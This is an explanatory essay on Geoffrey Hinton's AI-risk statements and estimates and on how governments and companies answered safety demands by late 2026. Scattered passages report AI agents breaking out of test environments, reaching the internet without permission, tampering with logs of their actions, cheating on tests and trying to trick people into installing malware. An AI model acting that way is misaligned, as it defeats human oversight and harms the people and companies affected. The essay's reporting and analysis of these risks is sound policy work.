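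The answers also depended heavily on how the researchers phrased their questions. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but they gave the same chance that every human occupation would be fully automated by 2116. The two milestones are not identical, but it is hard to see why the second should take 69 years longer. Given this gap, the respondents probably do not have precise views on whether AI will kill them either.

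The survey has other limitations as a test of the signatories' views. Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and her colleagues contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more or less likely than others to answer. Brauner helped write both the survey and the *Science* paper, so the survey is not wholly independent of the signatories. It took place in the autumn of 2023, after months of headlines about Hinton's warnings, which some respondents had presumably taken into account.

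The survey is also three years old. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one researchers had given in a similar survey a year before. Opinions that change this fast could now be much closer to Hinton's or more divided, and the 2023 answers cannot show which.

### Measuring the effect of an endorsement

None of this isolates the effect of Hinton's name on people's opinions. The people who signed after him differed from those who refused in many ways, and both groups were exposed to the same month of news, which could also have affected their views. A randomised experiment would avoid these problems by showing one group the extinction statement alone and another group the same statement with Hinton's name and credentials, then asking both whether they agreed with it.

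With 1,000 people in each group and agreement near 50%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.4 percentage points. If 50% agreed without the name and 56% with it, the name would probably have made a difference. A third group could see Hinton's endorsement together with LeCun's objection, which would be closer to what newspaper readers saw in 2023. The effect might well be smaller in that group.

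Hendrycks described no trial of this kind. He relied on what he knew about the people he was asking, and the length of the list suggests that he knew them well. He would have learned little from an experiment on the general public, because a stranger's reaction to a famous name is a poor guide to how a professor reacts to the signature of someone whose papers they have read for twenty years.

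## Hinton's reasons for signing and for declining to sign

Hinton did not sign the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In October 2025 he signed a call for a prohibition that could last far longer, although he had said that July that nobody would stop the development of AI.

### Why he did not sign the pause letter

Hinton gave his reasons in early May 2023, once his departure from Google was public. He told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies while he still worked at Google. His opinions were also changing quickly that spring. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether AI would become more intelligent than people.

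Hinton kept quiet in March because of his job at Google, but he still rejected the letter after he left. He told CNN that he had not signed because people in China would carry on working on AI if people in America stopped. He told Reuters that a pause was completely unrealistic.

PauseAI, a group that wants AI development halted, displays Hinton's remark from the same week that "it might be quite sensible to just stop developing these things any further", but leaves out the rest. Speaking at a conference run by *MIT Technology Review*, Hinton went on to say that it was naive to expect anyone to stop, because countries would compete and governments would want AI for weapons. He also said that petitions asking for a halt were silly. Hinton thought the pause letter was pointless, whereas Yann LeCun thought it was wrong about the danger.

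He signed the extinction statement at the end of that month. The statement proposed no remedy, which suited what he was saying at the time, because he was sure of the danger but not of what to do about it. Fortune (2023) reported that he thought AI might prove more urgent than climate change. The solution to climate change was obvious ("just stop burning carbon"), but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

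### How likely he thinks a catastrophe is

In March 2023 CBS asked Hinton about the chances of AI wiping out humanity, and he would say only that it was "not inconceivable". He later gave probabilities, though not always for the same event.

| Date | Event | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | AI wipes out humanity | "Not inconceivable" |
| June 2024 | AI proves an existential threat | Above 50% on his own judgment, 10–20% after allowing for other people's |
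| December 2024 | Extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |
| April 2025 | AI takes control from people | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | AI escapes human control | Well above 1% and well below 99% |

In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with the evaluation group METR, Hinton said he thought the risk was above 50%, but that he usually quoted 10–20% because people he knew thought it was lower.

Hinton also uses the 10–20% range loosely. He had earlier put the risk of extinction at 10%, and when BBC Radio 4 asked in December 2024 whether he had changed his mind, he said not really and gave 10–20%. He gave the same range for a takeover in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. The two figures can't both be exact and cover the same period, because every takeover would then have to end in extinction, and Hinton thinks people could live alongside an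 AI that was in charge and cared about them.

By September 2026, Hinton's range of estimates was very wide. He told ABC Radio in Australia that people were estimating the odds on instinct and that nobody knew what figure to give (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

Later that month Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the 10–20% figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton told the *Guardian* that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

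Huang is right about the number, and Hinton has more or less conceded the point. The bus argument doesn't need an exact number, because a sensible passenger would stay off whether the risk was 5% or 40%. Its weakness is that a passenger can wait for the next bus and lose little, while a country that holds back AI may give up new medicines and cannot stop other countries from going ahead.

The May 2023 statement names no odds, so it does not commit a signatory to any of these figures. With stakes this high, even a small chance could deserve priority. About eight billion people are alive, so a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to an average of eight million deaths:

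0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million

That is slightly more than the number of COVID-19 deaths that governments have reported.

### How he came to sign a prohibition

Three months before the superintelligence statement, Hinton told the podcast One Decision that he did not think there was "any chance that we'll stop the development of AI". He said the only hope was to work out how to build a superintelligent AI that was benevolent. He nevertheless signed the statement, which demanded a ban on superintelligence.

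He may have changed his mind between July and October, but what he said afterwards makes this unlikely. GZERO Media (2025) reported that in December 2025, seven weeks after the launch, he was still proposing that developers give AI something like "maternal instincts", so that it would care about people even when it was more intelligent than they were. He had promoted the same idea in August. He did move towards restraint in September 2026, when he called Dario Amodei's appeal to slow AI development sensible. But slowing development is much less than stopping it, and a slowdown had become more realistic than in 2023 because Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, was asking for one.

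A better explanation is that he supported the aim but didn't expect governments to adopt it. In April 2025 he complained that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation, and said the public had to "put pressure on governments", according to Fortune (2025). A statement with tens of thousands of signatures applies that kind of pressure even if no government passes the ban. If so, he had changed his opinion of petitions since 2023 without changing his forecast of what governments would do.

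In May 2023 Hinton expected governments to develop AI for weapons, yet that October he told *60 Minutes* that they should commit to not building battlefield robots, Fortune (2023) reported. He was evidently willing to call for a ban that he had good reason to think governments would resist.

The wording of the 2025 statement also removes part of the contradiction. In July Hinton was talking about AI development in general, while the statement calls for a ban only on superintelligence, and only until its two conditions are met. SiliconANGLE (2025) missed this difference and described the signatories as wanting to suspend the development of AGI, which would have been much harder to reconcile with his remark. The first condition, scientific consensus on safety, also depends on the research that he had called the only hope.

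His comments are often conditional in the same way. He has compared AI to a tiger cub, which should worry its owner "unless you can be very sure" that it will not want to kill them when it grows up. In September 2026 he told ABC Radio that nobody knew whether people could control systems more intelligent than themselves, and that it would be foolish to build such systems until someone had solved the problem. This is close to the statement's first condition, though he said it almost eleven months after signing.

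The safety condition makes Hinton's wishes consistent, since he wants people to learn how to make superintelligence safe and not to build it until they have. It does not reconcile the ban with his forecast, because a ban works only if companies stop short of superintelligence, and in July 2025 he gave no sign of expecting that. His signature makes most sense as pressure for a conditional ban that he favoured but did not expect to see. The second condition, strong public buy-in, fits his comments less well. He wanted the public to push for regulation, which is a smaller role than a veto over a system that scientists had already declared safe.

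### Evaluators inside the companies

Hinton signed at least three more joint texts in September and October 2026, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments that summer. One was a public letter from more than 100 experts who wanted independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company. According to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, the evaluators would review the AI systems, any harm they had caused, and how companies train, deploy and oversee them.

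David Duvenaud, a Toronto computer scientist who had led an evaluation team at Anthropic, signed because he thought companies should not be "grading their own homework". The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, organised the letter. Its members would presumably do some of the work they were recommending, so they had their own interest in the recommendation.

This letter is far milder than the 2025 statement. Under its terms, a company could build superintelligence while evaluators watched, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged to give evaluators access.

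### The September paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September Hinton and 21 co-authors published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what might happen when AI does most of the research that improves AI. It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Seven of the 22, including Hinton and Bengio, had also written the *Science* paper. The *Science* paper had no authors from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the new one included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

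Most of the evidence that AI research is being automated comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, one company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

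More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*. This is usually defined as the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. If better software also enlarges the AI workforce in the same proportion, each doubling takes less time than the last when *r* is above 1, but takes longer when *r* is below 1, and progress fades.

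With *r* at 1.5, for example, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the one before:

2^(1/1.5 − 1) ≈ 0.79

If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.2 months and the third 2.5. Ten doublings take about 17 months, and by the end progress is ten times as fast as at the start. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They similarly calculate that within about a year and a half of full automation, progress could become ten times faster, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

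This calculation assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else holds research back. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, training data, and time for training runs, which can last three months or more. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they do. The evidence, which Chan and colleagues describe as preliminary and sometimes mixed, justifies collecting more data but is too weak to support a forecast.

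Hinton promoted the paper on X on 3 October. According to a Chinese news article, Dong's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, he wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon.

The co-authors fear that AI could advance faster than societies can adapt, that people could lose control of it, and that one government or company could gain overwhelming power. They cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of losing control. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents separate security tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

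Chan and colleagues want governments to consider:

- making companies report how far they have automated their research and how fast their AI is improving
- placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies
- setting safety requirements for further development, which could include a limit on how much AI may improve in a given period
- preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres
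- developing tools to verify international agreements on the pace of AI
- writing emergency plans for loss of control, mass unemployment and international conflict

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by GovAI, the research institute where Chan works, is blunter and refers to "a speed limit on capabilities growth". In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) highlighted the proposals for mandatory incident reports and for ways to pause certain work.

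Unlike the 2025 statement, the paper does not call for a prohibition on superintelligence. A company that met the safety requirements and kept to the speed limit could eventually build it, whatever the public thought. The milder demand may have been necessary to include Pachocki and Clark, whose employers are trying to automate AI research. But the paper is much more practical. Governments could demand the reports now, and they could not enforce a prohibition without some way to see what the companies are doing and stop a workload.

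Chan and colleagues also raise the objection that a government with the power to slow AI research could use that power against every company except one it favours. The 2025 signatories left this objection out.

### The October letter on containment

On 13 October Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to oversee AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. They wanted the body to set containment standards and to keep, and eventually publish, a register of serious security incidents (Reuters, 2026, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*). Developers would at first keep such systems isolated from outside networks and under independent oversight. The signatories wanted companies to adopt strict standards immediately rather than wait for governments to create the body.

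David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said that he and the other drafters had consulted both AI and security researchers because models were "breaking containment during testing". According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), nearly 70 of the signatories were Canadian.

The October letter is stricter than the 2025 statement for some systems and looser for others. A company that built superintelligence on a sealed network could comply with the letter but would break the 2025 prohibition on development. A model that is good at hacking but mediocre at everything else would be covered by the letter but not by the prohibition. The letter also names an institution and gives it two specific tasks, while the 2025 statement doesn't specify enforcement.

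The narrower demand fits Hinton's view that little time is left. In an interview published the same day, he told the *Guardian* that people had only "a couple of years" to adapt to AI. Companies can disconnect a test system from the internet within a week, but a treaty banning superintelligence could easily take more than two years to negotiate.

LeCun did not sign this letter either. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures rather than evidence of an existential risk. Better containment is a sensible remedy for engineering failures, so his argument, even if correct, gives little reason to oppose what the scientists asked for.

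## What governments and companies did about the demands

By December 2026, governments and companies had partly met several of the demands Hinton had signed or co-written, but had met none in full.

| Demand | Document | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Extinction statement | Partly met | Governments hold summits and run safety institutes, but spend little on them |
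| Mandatory risk assessment | *Science* paper | Partly met | EU law requires it, but in the United States only a few states have such laws |
| Safety cases | *Science* paper | Partly met | Developers justify their models to EU officials, who need not approve them before release |
| If-then commitments | *Science* paper | Partly met | Leading companies have made them, and have also weakened them |
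| One third of AI research budgets for safety | *Science* paper | Unmet | The evidence available points to a much smaller share |
| Licences for exceptionally capable systems | *Science* paper | Unmet | China vets public chatbots before launch, but no government licenses the development of frontier AI |
| Power to halt development and deployment | *Science* paper | Partly met | The EU can take a model off its market, but has no clear power to stop its training |
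| Prohibition on superintelligence | Superintelligence statement | Unmet | No state has adopted one |

### Summits and safety institutes

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not use the word "extinction". They also backed an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chairs and Hinton advises.

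At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Later hosts focused less on safety. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. At the French summit, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The United States and Britain both refused to sign that summit's closing declaration, although one of Britain's complaints was that it did too little about national security.

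Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit to test models and study their dangers. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names. Both bodies continued to test models under their new names, the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States.

Since the extinction statement puts AI alongside nuclear war, nuclear spending is a reasonable yardstick for the budgets of government AI institutes. In 2024 the US Department of Energy had about $2.6 billion to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and materials, while the American AI institute had $10 million. Britain's institute gets roughly £66 million a year, which is still only about a thirtieth of the American nuclear programme's budget. Guarding plutonium costs more than testing software, so nobody should expect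 equal budgets, but a government that spends 260 times as much on one risk as on the other is not treating them as comparable priorities.

### Risk assessment by law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to what Hinton and his co-authors wanted. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. These duties took effect in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them.

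A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. For each new model, a signatory has to send the European Commission a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. This report is close to a safety case, but the company can release the model without waiting for an official's approval.

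Newsom signed California's SB 53, a milder law, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. According to the Future of Life Institute, it introduced the first American transparency rules for AI companies' safety protocols, whistleblower protections, and a way to report critical incidents. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law does not require independent audits or forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have.

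New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to publish and follow plans for assessing risks, using outside assessors, preventing theft and responding to incidents. If they change a plan, they will have to publish their reasons within 30 days. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents a new enforcement office, which developers fund through fees, as one of the law's main advantages over California's.

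In both California and New York, the company writes its own plan. Suppose a developer's plan gives outside testers two days with each new model, when the work needs two months. California could punish the developer for skipping the test, but not for allowing too little time. New York's office can issue rules, so it may eventually be able to deal with short testing periods as well.

The penalties differ greatly. The EU's rules on AI models allow fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. California can seek at most $1 million per violation, which is less than an hour's revenue for that company. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

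The laws' sponsors do not think the laws are enough. On 3 September 2026, five legislators from New York, Illinois and California published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They asked the frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify, and wrote that coordinated slowing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They still wanted legislation, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

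### If-then promises by companies

Anthropic published the first well-known set of if-then commitments in September 2023, a month before the preprint of the *Science* paper. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By 2025, the evaluation group METR had counted 12 companies with such policies.

Companies have sometimes kept these promises. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy called for. But companies have also loosened their rules. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safeguards were adequate.

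Hinton and his co-authors wanted regulators to turn companies' best commitments into binding standards, and this has partly happened. The New York assemblyman Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, said that all it does is "put those commitments into law", as quoted in TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. He was answering opponents who wanted no state regulation at all. If his description is right, the law will require no more than the companies had already promised.

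The federal government has relied on promises too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although the White House was considering making it so (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The outside audits are a real step towards what the *Science* paper asked for, but companies can abandon them without breaking the law.

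### Safety's share of research money

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their research budgets goes to safety. The best public evidence is still the count of conference papers. In 2026, 8.3% of those papers were about safety, a quarter of the budget share Hinton and his co-authors wanted.

In July 2023 OpenAI made a promise that outsiders could have checked, pledging 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that would work out how to control superintelligence. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Anthropic has been vaguer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying the risks, addressing them and informing the public. That fraction could be 10% or 40%, and it covers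 public communication as well as research.

A company could have met the demand to spend a third of its research budget on safety without anyone knowing, but this is unlikely because the company would have strong reason to advertise the spending.

### The power to halt

The European Commission can order a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. This covers deployment, which is half of what the *Science* paper asked for. A company could still train the same model in the United States and use it for its own research.

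On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the US government about AI training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The order did not give the government power to stop these runs, but it meant officials would know about them. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025.

Congress has not met the demands. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). But *AI Tech Brief* reported that many senior Democrats privately preferred to hold back any legislative text on frontier AI until the next Congress, when they expected to control the House.

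The companies decide when to stop. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. Both pauses came after failures that a regulator with the power to halt development would try to prevent.

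### Superintelligence as a goal

No state has prohibited superintelligence. No government backs the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at a research institute, and the bill from Sanders and Casar has not become law.

The companies continued to pursue superintelligence after the October 2025 statement. Altman had written that January that OpenAI was beginning to aim for superintelligence, and Meta had named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer. Two weeks after the statement, Microsoft announced a team to build what it called "humanist superintelligence".

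The companies' language became more cautious in 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he believes that somebody can. The signatories of the prohibition want scientists to agree that AI can be built safely before development goes ahead, whereas Amodei is relying on his company's judgment.

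### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" AI research done by AI. They feared that AI would soon take over AI research and that its capabilities would then grow too fast for people to understand or control.

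The signatories wanted the means to carry out a slowdown later and did not ask for one now, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* emphasised. These might include ways to check how much computing power a foreign laboratory is using for automated research, so each side could see whether the other had slowed down. One signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, also mentioned antitrust law. Competitors who privately agree to hold back their products may be breaking it, which is a good reason to involve the government from the start.

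thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives a count of 1,224 signatories and an earlier breakdown by company. It shows 546 at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google DeepMind, which came to 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of their staff, using employee numbers from LinkedIn. The letter therefore doesn't show what most employees think. But many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter.

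Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, also signed the letter. He had called the October 2025 statement silly because it avoided the practical questions. He wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. This is consistent with his earlier criticism, since the letter calls for preparing the means to slow down before deciding whether to do so.

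Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the employees had "softpedaled". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commute. He also doubted that the "security measures" the signatories wanted time to develop could contain a self-improving superintelligent system. Mowshowitz agreed with some of this but thought stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. CAIS had also accepted weaker wording in 2023 to get more people to sign.

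### Amodei's plan for legislation

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. At the end of November he followed this with an outline for a federal law based on five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Developers must test the models and submit to audits.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
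4. Speed limits prevent AI from taking over the whole process of improving AI.
5. Government paces the frontier as a whole, and can block training that is too risky.

The first two resemble European law, and Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. The speed limit is new. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. A company could still take about four to six such steps a year, so capabilities could rise very quickly, but evaluators would have time to examine each model before it helped build the next one.

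The plan falls far short of a prohibition. It sets no limit on how capable AI may eventually become, and it does not make development depend on public support. Blocking one dangerous training run would halt only that run. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Altman and Brockman's limits

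Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

Their suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4:

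(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(1/3) = (1/64)^(1/3) = 1/4

The model's perplexity is 4, equivalent to choosing each word from four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for every company's models.

Perplexity is easy to calculate and, unlike the definitions of superintelligence in the 2025 statement, gives a single number. But it is an odd way to compare AI with people, because language models were already better than humans at guessing the next word by 2022, when nobody would have called them superintelligent. It is also a poor measure of danger, since a company can train a model to be much better at breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

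Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). That is a little harsh, because Altman and Brockman do say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but every existing model complies with the proposal until someone sets a specific number.

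| Proposal | May companies continue towards superintelligence? | What could stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No | The ban itself, until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Yes | Nothing yet; governments would gain the tools to slow them later |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Yes, with waits between models | Government, by blocking a risky training run |
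| Altman and Brockman's limits, November 2026 | Yes, up to the current limit | A failure to show adequate safeguards |

### Who gains from slower development

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Much of the suspicion is the familiar charge of regulatory capture. That charge is more serious in 2026 than it was in 2023, because the extinction statement proposed no rule that a company could shape in its favor, and now a company is drafting legislation.

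In October the investor David Sacks, who advises Trump, attacked a bill that he said Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. The bill treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

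He has a point about the threshold. GPT-4 passed it in 2023 and cost about $100 million by one estimate. If chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective each year, as the *Science* paper assumed, the same computation would cost about $36 million three years later (100 ÷ 1.4³), which a well-funded start-up can afford. Congress could solve most of this problem by also considering a developer's revenue, as California does, so the objection is a better reason to amend such a bill than to reject it.

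Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, objected to who was making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that begins while one company is ahead could help it stay ahead.

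Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, though neither has an interest in protecting Anthropic's lead. Their support suggests that the proposal was not simply a trick against rivals, but it could still give all the large companies an advantage over newcomers. The speed limit is the hardest part to explain as self-interest, because it would first restrict whichever company came closest to automating its research, and Anthropic is one of the most likely to do so. Karpf's question about who should set the pace still deserves an answer. The employees and Amodei give government a large role, while Altman and Brockman start with an agreement among the companies.

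### Officials who cited the documents

Two political leaders quoted the extinction statement in full within five months of its publication. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, then proposed an international panel of experts on AI, like the one on climate change. Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, quoted it on 26 October in the speech announcing the country's AI safety institute. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk for now.

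These are the clearest signs that the statement reached policymakers, but Sunak had begun acting on AI before it came out. His government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, the forerunner of the institute, in April 2023, so the statement can't have caused that spending. On 24 May, six days before the statement was published, he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei and discussed "existential threats" with them. The statement gave him a respectable sentence to quote and probably made a summit on AI safety easier to defend.

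Biden's executive order required some of the reporting that the *Science* paper called for. The order was far too long to have been written in the six days after the paper's preprint came out, so the preprint cannot explain it. One of Biden's aides told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about.

The EU's AI Act also predates the *Science* article. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and the Parliament approved the final text two months before the article was published. Bengio, who co-wrote the article, had a more direct effect afterwards, when he helped to lead the drafting of the code of practice's rules on reducing risk. In a New York State Senate release promoting their bill, the RAISE Act's sponsors then cited Europe's progress as a sign that "this can be done".

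They also cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, on the danger of losing control of AI. The headline of the New York State Senate's release, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, instead invoked Sam Altman, beginning with the statement that he is right. California's legislators based SB 53 largely on a report by experts whom Newsom had convened after he vetoed SB 1047. Hinton's co-authors and fellow signatories had some influence in these cases, but there is little sign that the three documents themselves did.

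A draft bill on data centres from Sanders's office quotes the superintelligence statement and names Hinton, and it is the one clear case of a response to that statement. Most of the other activity in 2026 followed the incidents of that summer. When Bores and other state legislators called for a pacing framework in September, they cited AI agents that had cheated on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They did not mention any of the three documents.

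Krueger mentioned one of them to Canadian legislators in February, before those incidents, when he asked them to make a slowdown or pause the country's "number one foreign policy priority". Meeting that request would require much more of Canada's prime minister than quoting a 22-word statement.
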